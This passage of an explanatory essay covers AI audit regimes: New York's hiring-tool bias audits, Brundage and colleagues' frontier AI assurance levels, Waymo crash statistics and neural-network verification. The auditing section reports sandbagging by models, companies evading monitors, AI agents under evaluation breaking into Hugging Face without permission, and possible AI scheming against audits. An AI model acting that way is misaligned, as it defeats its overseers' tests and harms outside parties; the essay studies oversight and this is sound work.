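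The ratio doesn't measure whether applicants are suited to the job. If the table above described a hiring tool, with "flagged" meaning "invited to interview" and the base rate meaning the share of suitable applicants, the tool would invite 50% of group A and 20% of group B. Group B's impact ratio would be 0.4, far below four-fifths, even though suitable applicants had the same chance of an interview in both groups. A tool that chose candidates by lottery would have a ratio close to 1 if the groups were large. Someone who thinks employers should correct for unequal schooling might treat the 0.4 ratio as a warning, while someone who thinks employers should reward only present ability might not.

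For tools that score candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) at Holistic AI, a company that carries out these audits, argued in *Local Law 144* that this comparison can miss bias elsewhere in the range of scores. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1, even if men have all of the top 20 scores and an employer who interviews only those 20 candidates would see no women.

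The city's rules also don't specify what the auditor should examine. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that it could be the tool alone, the whole hiring decision including the people involved, or some part of it. Two competent auditors could therefore reach different results for the same employer.

### How many employers published an audit?

For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers recruited 155 Cornell University students to look for the required documents as a job seeker would. The researchers randomly sampled 391 employers from a list made up mostly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on two job sites. The researchers checked what the students found and wrote to the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

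The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices sent only to applicants, and employers of Cornell graduates are not typical of employers across the city.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. Some may not use such tools, and the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies can therefore use identical software and have different duties. Each employer decides for itself whether its use is covered. Of 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The study's title refers to the fact that nobody outside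 a company can check such a claim and tell a breach from an exemption.

Nearly all the impact ratios in the published reports were above 0.8, but this may reflect which audits employers chose to publish more than how the hiring tools perform. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a financial reason to withhold poor results. The city fines them at most $1,500 per violation per day, but a rejected candidate could use a published low ratio as evidence in a lawsuit for much more money.

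Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8, a less favorable result than the earlier one. The two findings are compatible because an audit contains many ratios, and a single low one puts it in the 53%. None of the low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone.

Even these results are uncertain, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the example of 100 men and 100 women, suppose the tool also assessed 50 people of unknown sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would fall to 40 in 150 and their impact ratio to 0.53. If it advanced all 50, the ratio would rise to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants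 with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

Some of the audits could not have revealed bias. The rules let employers pool their data, so an employer can post an audit that contains little or no information about its own applicants. When there is too little real data, auditors may use test data. In at least one case, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the audit did not test how the tool scores people.

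### Enforcement up to 2026

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and at first it relied on complaints. Candidates rarely know that a tool has assessed them, so they are unlikely to complain. In December 2025, the state comptroller published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the department.

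The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. In certification, accreditation and second-level monitoring are supposed to catch this kind of failure. Here it went unnoticed for two years because nobody was reviewing the department's checks.

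The department accepted most of the recommendations and promised to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. By November 2026, it had a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm lists algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities and advises companies to take stock of their automated hiring tools.

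Stronger enforcement would help with missing and defective audits, but employers would still be the first to decide whether the law covers them. In September 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* said the law seemed too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully. The law may have had a small effect, since one employer told the *Null Compliance* researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York.

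### Can an assessor judge the process instead?

Defenders of ethical certification can reply that an assessor can check how a company reached and explained its decisions without settling moral disputes. The assessor can check whether the company identified the people its system affects, consulted them, chose a measure of fairness and published its reasons in terms that people with other moral views can examine. The parent who objects to the essay program's marking rule could still agree that the company had disclosed the rule, explained it and answered objections.

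Some auditors already work partly in this way. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), whose contributors have carried out audits under New York's law, argues that mathematics alone cannot capture the effects of bias. It therefore keeps the impact-ratio test, which measures outcomes, and adds process criteria on governance and risk assessment.

The obvious objection is ethics washing, because a company can stage a process more easily than a result. It could invite six teachers to a meeting, record their objections, release the essay program unchanged and still show an assessor evidence of consultation. New York's audits show how readily people use a completed procedure to make claims about results. Gerchick and colleagues quote a vendor that said its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version omitted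 the number of applicants in each group. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

I think the objection defeats weak process criteria but leaves stronger ones standing.

 

An assessor can check the company's process without deciding whether dialect should count. A scheme can require the company to choose its measure, groups and cut-off before the test, so that nobody can pick the most flattering figure afterwards. It can also require the company to publish the result, good or bad. The assessor can interview the six teachers, find out what happened to their objections, and ask the company to justify each rejection.

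New York's law had few of these protections. Employers decided whether the law covered them, and those with bad results could withhold the results at little risk. The law's record is therefore strong evidence against letting the company under assessment make such choices, but it cannot show whether a stricter process would work.

Process criteria also involve moral judgements. Somebody has to decide who counts as affected, and a company that consulted the schools that buy its program but none of the pupils would be making a contestable choice. An honest process can also lead to a decision that many people think is wrong. In that case, an assessor could accurately certify that the company made its decision openly and gave its reasons, which is a narrower claim than that the program is ethical.

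An assessor can judge some outcomes by the law instead of a moral theory. In 2023, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled a case over hiring software that automatically rejected all older applicants. An assessor could have found that fault with a few test applications and called it unlawful without debating how to measure fairness. A bias audit under New York's law could have missed it, because that law requires figures only for sex, race and ethnicity.

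## Why do Brundage and colleagues doubt that safety can be verified, and what do they propose?

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, and many co-authors argued that outsiders can check narrow claims about an AI system more easily than broad ones, and that society usually cares more about the broad ones. This difficulty remains even when everybody wants the same result. Safety looks easier to certify than ethics because people agree about it more. For example, people who disagree about whether an essay program should accept dialect will mostly agree that an AI system should not help a stranger break into a hospital's computers.

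The report began with a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019, where 35 people from universities, companies and civil society groups discussed trust in AI development. While writing it up, the authors narrowed their subject to *verifiable claims*, meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can show to be likely or unlikely. "Our essay program is fair" is too vague to qualify. A developer could instead claim that "on 2,000 pairs of essays that differ only in dialect, the average marks differ by less than half a point." An assessor who had the essays and the program could soon refute this if it were false. However, a parent wants to know whether the program is fair, and the narrower claim covers only part of that question.

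### What the authors doubted in 2020

Brundage and colleagues wrote that "safety writ large" is "inherently harder to verify" than performance on one safety metric, and that claims about a system's overall benefit to society are harder to verify than claims about its effects in a specific setting. They added in a footnote, "Not all important claims admit verification." They did not say that safety is impossible to verify, and they thought developers could offer more evidence than was usual at the time.

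Brundage and colleagues also doubted that people would always ask for evidence or act on it. Buyers may never ask for proof of a claim that an assessor could easily check. People who say they value privacy often choose a product for its convenience or brand, and the authors did not think consumers should bear the burden of checking anyway. Even after somebody shows a claim is false, the developer may change nothing, because the people a system harms often lack the political power to resist it. The authors concluded that regulation would be necessary. New York's hiring law later ran into both problems. Few employers published an audit, and an employer that published a bad result could keep using its tool.

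Brundage and colleagues were also cautious about auditing. Nobody had yet established techniques or best practices for auditing AI systems. They were unsure whether licensing auditors was feasible, because AI methods and uses vary so much, and suggested that licensing them for a single specialty might work better. They left open who would pay for the audits. Mathematical certificates that a system withstands hostile inputs covered only a limited range of inputs.

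Brundage and colleagues still recommended auditing. The first of their ten recommendations was a task force to research how to conduct and fund third-party audits. An outside auditor could see trade secrets and personal data that a developer has good reason not to publish, and then state whether the developer's claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness were accurate. They described private auditing as a complement to government regulation, not a substitute. Their other recommendations included payments to outsiders who report bias or safety faults, logs that let an investigator trace how a developer built and ran a system, and *red teaming*, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses.

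### From narrow evidence to a broad claim

An assurance case is one way to connect narrow evidence to a broad claim. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* draws on a method called Claims, Arguments, Evidence, which engineers use in aviation, nuclear power and defence. The developer states a main claim, divides it into smaller ones, gives evidence for each, and explains why the evidence supports the claim. Any claim without support counts as an assumption that readers can see.

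The essay company might claim that its program does not mark pupils down for dialect. It could divide this into three smaller claims:

- Matched essays in dialect and in standard English received the same marks in a test.
- The matched essays resemble what pupils actually write.
- Schools run the same version of the program that the company tested.

The evidence would be the test results, a comparison with real schoolwork, and software records. A critic who accepts the test results can still dispute that the tests resemble real schoolwork, and both sides know what evidence would settle the dispute.

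The method makes a broad claim easier to examine, but someone still has to judge whether the smaller claims together prove it. In this example they leave a gap, since none covers pupils who write partly in dialect and partly in a second language. Engineers have had decades to learn which gaps matter in a nuclear plant, while AI developers are still learning which ones matter in their systems.

Brundage and his co-authors do not appear to have commented directly on the IEEE's call for certification, though in 2020 they mentioned the IEEE as one of several forums in which developers could exchange information. Their argument does give reason to doubt the call, because they held that general claims are hard to verify, and "safe and ethically sound" is about as general as a claim about a product can be. By the same reasoning, they would have less trouble with a certificate that a product meets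 one precise, testable criterion. Like the IEEE committee, they wanted independent assessors.

### Why the 2026 proposal audits companies

Brundage later left OpenAI. In January 2026, he announced the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that campaigns for outside audits of the most advanced AI, as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reported. It had raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage called it a think tank that was "more action-oriented than usual" and would run some pilot audits to get the practice started. AVERI does not intend to become a large audit firm.

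In the same month, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) set out what such audits should involve. Its 48 authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and of UL Solutions, a descendant of Underwriters Laboratories. These staff know the work well, but their employers could gain business if the proposal succeeds. As in 2020, not every author endorses every claim.

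The proposal covers developers of general-purpose systems that are at most a year behind the best. It focuses on developers that keep private their models' *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. Auditors would assess four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended system behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. For each, they would check whether the company's claims are true and compare its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice.

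Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because an accurate finding about one system can mislead people about the rest. They call this an *abstraction error* and describe four ways it happens. A developer may run other models, such as research versions or versions for particular customers, with weaker safeguards than the one the auditor saw. It may change the audited system by adding a tool or relaxing a filter. A model that refuses dangerous requests in an ordinary chat may still contribute to harm within a larger program that lets it use many tools over a long task. And a company with a well-defended public product may protect its model weights poorly, so a thief could run the model without safeguards.

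Such errors are also a problem for the assurance case, which uses smaller claims to support a larger one. If safe components can make an unsafe whole, an auditor has to examine the whole as well. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed this move from auditing models to auditing organisations on *Scaling Laws*, a Lawfare podcast.

The auditor would study a company's models and the software around them, its computing hardware, and how its managers make decisions about safety. Hardware matters because training a powerful model takes a great deal of computing power. If a company has far more computing power than its known projects use, it may be training a model it has not disclosed. Brundage and his co-authors had already suggested this check in 2020.

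### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. A high level is not evidence of good safety, because an auditor could be very confident that a company's safeguards are poor.

To see how the levels differ, suppose a developer claims that none of the systems it runs, for customers or its own staff, can reliably help someone carry out a novel cyberattack.

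**AAL-1** provides limited assurance. The auditor examines one system, usually for a few weeks. The developer provides access to several versions of it through an API, the interface that other programs use to send requests to a model. The auditor can read the model's written reasoning, switch off the filters that block dangerous requests and answers, see some internal documents and interview key staff. After three weeks of private tests and some red teaming, the auditor might report no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The audit might miss an ability that only an expert could draw out, and it would miss any other model that the developer runs in-house. The auditor takes most of what the developer says on trust. Under some standards in other fields, this would not qualify as an audit.

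At **AAL-2 (moderate assurance)**, the auditor spends months at the company and relies mainly on direct evidence. The developer provides partial access to the inner workings of its main systems, samples of its training and testing logs, records of computing use, its safety cases, and information about past incidents. The auditor interviews staff in several departments, repeats a sample of the company's own tests, and looks for *sandbagging*, when a model deliberately does badly on a test. The auditor also confirms that the tested model is the one customers use.

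On the cyberattack claim, the auditor could now say that the company's tests give the same results when someone else runs them, and that managers followed their own rules before release. This would expose a developer that had reported only its favourable results. The auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody at the company is trying to deceive the auditor, so an undisclosed model could go unnoticed.

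At **AAL-3 (high assurance)**, the auditor stays for several years and can examine any system, process or decision. The developer gives full access to all its models, training data and internal messages about safety, and software monitors continuously for changes. Detailed accounts of computing use let the auditor say that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size. The evidence begins to match the claim, which covers every system the developer runs, only at this level. A company could still defeat the audit by tampering with the monitoring. Brundage and colleagues accept that someone who expected the company to cheat at every opportunity would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high.

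At **AAL-4**, which offers very high assurance, auditors assume that a rich and determined company is trying to cheat. Several independently chosen teams make unannounced inspections, keep logs that nobody can alter without leaving traces, and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Insiders can earn rewards for reporting hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues borrowed these ideas from arms control and intend them for uses such as checking an AI safety agreement between the United States and China. Auditors could rule out even a fairly small hidden system with its safeguards removed, though a completely new way of cheating might still work.

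| Level | Length | Rough cost | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 | Possible finding on the cyberattack claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already | Tests of one system found no such ability |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | The company's tests of the sampled systems hold up when repeated |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Perhaps several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 | The tests hold up, and no large undisclosed model exists |
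| AAL-4 | Continuous | Perhaps several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 | The same, even if the company tried to hide a model |

Brundage and colleagues call their cost figures very uncertain, and their dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on heavy investment starting soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits.

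The higher levels mostly add confidence that the auditor has seen everything and that nobody has lied, and do less to improve the tests themselves. An AAL-4 auditor might know of every model a company has trained, but the finding that none of them can help with a novel cyberattack would still depend on how well people can test for that ability. Deeper access does improve the tests, because an auditor who can study a model's internal workings may notice something that its answers don't show. Even so, Brundage and colleagues say an AAL-3 audit could miss unknown weaknesses in the industry's best safety methods.

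### When a conclusion expires

Because developers often change AI systems, Brundage and colleagues want each audit conclusion to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model's version, its safety settings and how customers access it. If any of these conditions changes materially, the auditor would flag or downgrade the conclusion until a review is complete. Alternatively, the conclusion could lapse after a fixed period.

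The faster something can change, the more often auditors would check it. They might review management and safety culture once or twice a year, with an extra review after a new release or a serious incident. Software would monitor settings that can change daily. If the developer in the example relaxed the filter that blocks questions about hacking, the software would automatically alert the auditor that the earlier finding about the developer's public product might no longer hold.

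It is hard to decide which changes are material. If every small update triggered a review, a company that updated its model weekly might never have a valid conclusion. A looser rule could miss a change that looks minor but has serious effects, and Brundage and colleagues warn that such changes happen. They acknowledge that the field has no agreed threshold.

### Audits and pilots in 2026

With deeper access, both sides have secrets to protect. The developer wants to keep its weights from leaking, and the auditor wants to hide the test questions so that the developer cannot train a model to answer them. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, had already worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute to try a method that protects both secrets, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

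A pilot linked to AVERI addressed the auditor's need to keep its tests hidden from the developer. Three Google DeepMind staff wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). They expected this guarantee to matter most in cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. Secrecy makes a test harder to cheat on, but the test can still measure the wrong thing.

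Engineers are also working on the developer's half. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May where over 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders could gather trustworthy evidence without unrestricted access to weights or computers. One technique on the agenda was the *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets a company prove a statement about its private data without revealing the data. Brundage and colleagues consider these proofs promising for the two highest levels, but so far too slow for large systems.

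The hardest practical test came when METR investigated a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that the evidence consisted of about 1,300 transcripts, many of them enormous, and some 1.2 million file fragments from a message board that the agents had used without permission. No small team could read all that, so METR had AI do much of the reading. METR repeatedly had to ask OpenAI, the company under investigation, to raise its usage limit, which eventually reached ten times the original. The AI use cost roughly $400,000, about as much as the proposal's estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit.

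METR described the AI agents it used as "often unreliable". An auditor who uses such agents to read evidence has to check the agents as well as the system under investigation. Brundage and colleagues want more automation in auditing, partly to reduce costs, but METR's experience suggests that checking the automated work will use up some of the savings. Brundage and colleagues also expect that auditors will one day have to rule out deception by an AI system as well as by its developer. In January 2026, they thought AI systems capable of very sophisticated scheming against an audit were at least a few months away.

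Some developers have begun to let assessors work inside their companies. According to Le Fil IA's *Un audit de trois semaines sur site chez OpenAI* (2026), METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks on site at OpenAI, which heavily redacted their report. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, for a first round of embedded assessments.

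Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that they had less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In September, after Anthropic made a similar pledge, Altman had pledged to embed evaluators with the same access as employees. OpenAI said the agreements fulfilled a separate commitment, under the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz thought this plausible.

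Brundage and colleagues suggest that embedding auditors with at least an employee's access is a simple way to achieve the continuous monitoring that assurance level AAL-3 requires. Assessors who can see only what a contract lists may do valuable work, but they cannot easily tell what the company left out.

### Which doubts remain

The 2026 proposal deals best with the complaint that nobody knew how to audit AI, because it describes what auditors should see and do and what they could still miss. The authors also seem readier to license auditors than they were in 2020. They recommend an oversight body to inspect auditors' work and an accreditation programme with separate endorsements for specialties such as biosecurity, much like the narrower licence they suggested in 2020.

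Brundage and colleagues write that there is no accepted and sufficiently detailed set of criteria for auditing frontier AI, and that existing laws contain few specific safety standards. An auditor may therefore spend much of the time checking whether a company follows its own rules. A company with weak rules could pass at a high assurance level, which would be a clear case of means-ends decoupling. Krywko also worries, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. More time and access will not help an auditor much if nobody has devised a good test for the latest abilities.

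The tension between broad and narrow claims has eased a little, because an auditor who studies the whole company can say more about its overall risk than one who tests a single model. Yet the proposal's sample conclusions remain narrow. The one for AAL-4 is that a company complied with agreed restrictions on further training for dangerous abilities, even allowing for attempts at evasion. That would be remarkable to establish, but it is a much smaller claim than "this company's AI is safe". Brundage and colleagues seem to have kept their 2020 view of broad claims and looked for ways to make the narrower ones more trustworthy.

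Brundage and colleagues also address a long-standing worry that nobody will ask for audits. Without a legal requirement, business customers and insurers might push developers to accept them, but the paper doubts that this will be enough, because some developers sell little to businesses and others, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., may not release products at all. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when buying AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence. They are more hesitant about a general mandate, which could burden developers without improving safety.

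The proposal offers least on corrective action. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports the view of a former leader of Meta's responsible AI work, now at the Center for Democracy and Technology, that outside testing alone will not make frontier models safe. Brundage and colleagues would send the full audit report to the company's board and senior managers, and in some cases to regulators, while the public would get a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw unfavourable conclusions. These measures would make a bad result harder to hide, but the company could still release the model unless a law, a customer or an insurer prevented it.

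## What can tests and mathematical proofs show about an AI system's safety?

An assessor can run a system many times and count its failures, or try to prove that a certain kind of failure is impossible. Tests can cover the whole system in realistic conditions, but they can only show that its failure rate is probably below some level. A proof covers every case within its scope, but that scope is usually narrow. An assessor also needs an argument that the tests and proofs are relevant to real use in order to support the kind of general claim that Brundage and colleagues found hard to verify.

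### How many failure-free trials does a claim need?

Suppose a warehouse robot has to stop whenever a worker steps into its path, and fails to do so with probability *r*. It passes one trial with probability 1 − *r*, and *n* independent trials in a row with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. An assessor who has seen no failures can rule out any value of *r* that would have made such a clean record very unlikely. By convention, this often means a chance of 5% or less, so the assessor needs

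(1 − *r*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

For small *r*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *r* is very close to −*r*, which gives

*n* = −ln(0.05)/*r*, or about 3/*r*.

The assessor needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the robot fails at most once in 10,000 encounters. A robot that fails at exactly that rate would still pass 5% of the time.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

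If a death occurs, the test can continue, but the required distance rises to about 435 million miles because the assessor has to add the probability of one death to the probability of none. After two deaths, it rises to about 578 million miles.

More ambitious claims need far more driving. To estimate a death rate to within 20%, an assessor has to observe about 96 deaths. Showing that cars are 20% safer than human drivers takes even more driving, because chance can easily hide such a small difference.

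| Claim, at 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | For reported injuries | For reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Failure rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before putting cars on sale. They recommended adding other methods, such as simulation and pilot studies, but expected some uncertainty to remain.

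*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) puts the tolerable rate of catastrophic failure in a critical aircraft system at about one per billion flight hours. To confirm that rate by testing alone would take a billion hours, or around 115,000 years. Certifiers can still approve aircraft because engineers understand in detail how the critical parts work and can explain why they should not fail.

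With that understanding, an assessor can infer more from each hour of testing. If an assessor knows only that a system has run for *n* hours without failing, it has a roughly even chance of running for another *n*. If the assessor also has good reason to be 95% confident that the system contains no dangerous faults, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that the same record justifies expecting about 10*n* more hours without failure. Engineers can then approve a small fleet for its first year and use that year's record to justify a second year.

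Training a machine-learning system adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the system works on examples, and nobody can fully explain why it works. Assessors may therefore have to rely more on testing than they would for a system whose design they understand, even though testing is weakest for the rare failures that matter most.

### What 271 million driverless miles show

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. The project became the robotaxi company Waymo, which had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the RAND figure.

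The total does not yet show that the cars are less deadly than human drivers, because there were deaths during those miles. The first fatal crash to involve a fully driverless vehicle happened in San Francisco in January 2025 and involved an empty Waymo stopped at a red light, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. Waymo was not at fault. Whether the crash counts as a failure depends on the rule the assessor chose beforehand, and Waymo's own comparisons count crashes regardless of fault. The same question applies to a death in Dallas in August 2026, when a car hit a man and caused him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

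Waymo says that it has driven too few miles to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths alone, but that may change soon. Its previous update, Waymo (2026), covered just over 220 million miles to the end of March, so the fleet added about 50 million in three months. If the cars caused 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, about 580 million miles would give Waymo a better than 80% chance of showing that they are safer. Bloomfield and Rushby describe wide support for a stricter target of 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers, because the public would not accept hundreds of deaths a year from driverless cars. Showing a hundredfold improvement would take 27.5 billion miles without a death, about a hundred times Waymo's total.

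The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. The first figure implies about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

The percentages for individual cities can be misleading. Waymo had no serious crashes in Los Angeles or Atlanta, so both count as a 100% reduction, but the evidence is much stronger for Los Angeles. Human drivers would have had about ten serious crashes over the 67 million miles Waymo drove there, and a fleet no better than human drivers would have had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of having none. Waymo had driven only 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, a distance over which human drivers would have had about two serious crashes. A fleet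 no better than human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of having none.

Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, but it publishes the data behind them, and its researchers describe their method in a peer-reviewed article, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied crashes from 2021 to 2024. A direct comparison with human drivers would have been unfair, because driverless-car companies had to report even tiny scrapes to the federal government, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the companies' description of each crash, judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police,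 and on that basis kept only 22% of 736 crashes.

On this measure, Waymo had 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. The judgements were subjective and the mileage came from Waymo, but the result agrees with studies that used other methods. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that no other company publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates.

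The IIHS study also shows how much the results depend on the comparison. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin it was 4% higher, on a small sample. Waymo's page gives a 90% reduction in injury crashes for San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures probably differ partly because they cover different years and types of crash. Geography may also contribute. Waymo weights the human figures towards the busy districts where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues compared the cars with drivers across the whole urban region, including Oakland.

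Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. This helps explain the low injury rate, but not why Waymo had fewer crashes of all kinds. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and old cars. Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, notes that newer cars do much better than the average car, which is about 12 years old. Researchers from the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared Waymo with newer cars over 25 million miles, and the result hardly changed. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than recent models and 92% fewer than all cars.

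On the existing evidence, Waymo's cars are considerably safer than human drivers on city streets in the cities it has served. The comparisons leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven little, and none of the cities has much snow. The comparisons also combine many versions of the software, so an assessor certifying the latest version can't treat all 271 million miles as tests of it.

Crash rates can also miss dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. In June 2026, nearly 4,000 Waymo robotaxis were recalled after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Others had passed school buses that were stopped with their red lights flashing. Waymo reported no collisions from this and changed its software in November 2025. A year later, the federal road safety regulator began to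 examine whether the change had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after it (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*). Children step out from behind school buses rarely enough that a fleet could pass many buses illegally without affecting its injury rate. Teoh and colleagues themselves warn that a lower crash rate than human drivers does not by itself make a driverless service "safe".

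### Proving a property of a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and passes on a number, which in a common design is zero if the sum is negative. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that the network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated range.

For example, suppose a single neuron receives an input *a* between 0.4 and 0.6 and an input *b* between 0.1 and 0.3, and calculates *a* − *b*. The result must lie between 0.1 and 0.5. If the network then doubles this number and adds 1, the output must lie between 1.2 and 2.0. So the network obeys a rule that the output must never exceed 2.5 for all of the infinitely many possible inputs, which no number of tests could establish.

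In larger networks, these ranges can become too wide to be useful. Suppose two neurons both pass on the same number, which lies between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one from the other. The answer is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only the two ranges will calculate that it could be anything from −1 to 1. It may then fail to prove something true. An exact verifier avoids this by treating each neuron's on and off states as separate cases. With 300 neurons there could be 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a 91-digit number, so the verifier has to rule out most of them without checking each one.

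Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved properties of experimental 300-neuron networks that advise drones how to avoid collisions. One proof showed that when another aircraft is far away and much slower, one of the network's output scores stays below a fixed threshold. For some other properties, the verifier found an input that broke the rule, and for others it ran out of time. They also showed that the general problem belongs to a class for which no known method stays fast as networks grow.

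The successful proofs cover only the network's response to five numbers, including the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so they do not show that two drones will never collide. A faulty sensor could supply the wrong distance, and the network would then give the correct advice for that distance rather than the real one.

With images, even stating the rule is difficult, because nobody can define mathematically which pictures show a pedestrian. Researchers usually prove only that the network gives the same answer for a particular picture and for every picture very close to it. Since 2022, the field's annual competition has included an image classifier with 138 million weights, and some of the problems involve checking only whether a change to one pixel could alter its answer. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, and in 2025 and 2026 exact verification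 was still used mainly on much smaller networks.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with much larger networks because it does not analyse their internal workings. A computer makes many copies of a picture and adds random noise to each, and the network classifies every copy. The smoothed system gives the most common answer. If the network labels most of the noisy copies "stop sign", a slight change to the original picture cannot change most of those labels, because the old and new sets of noisy copies overlap heavily.

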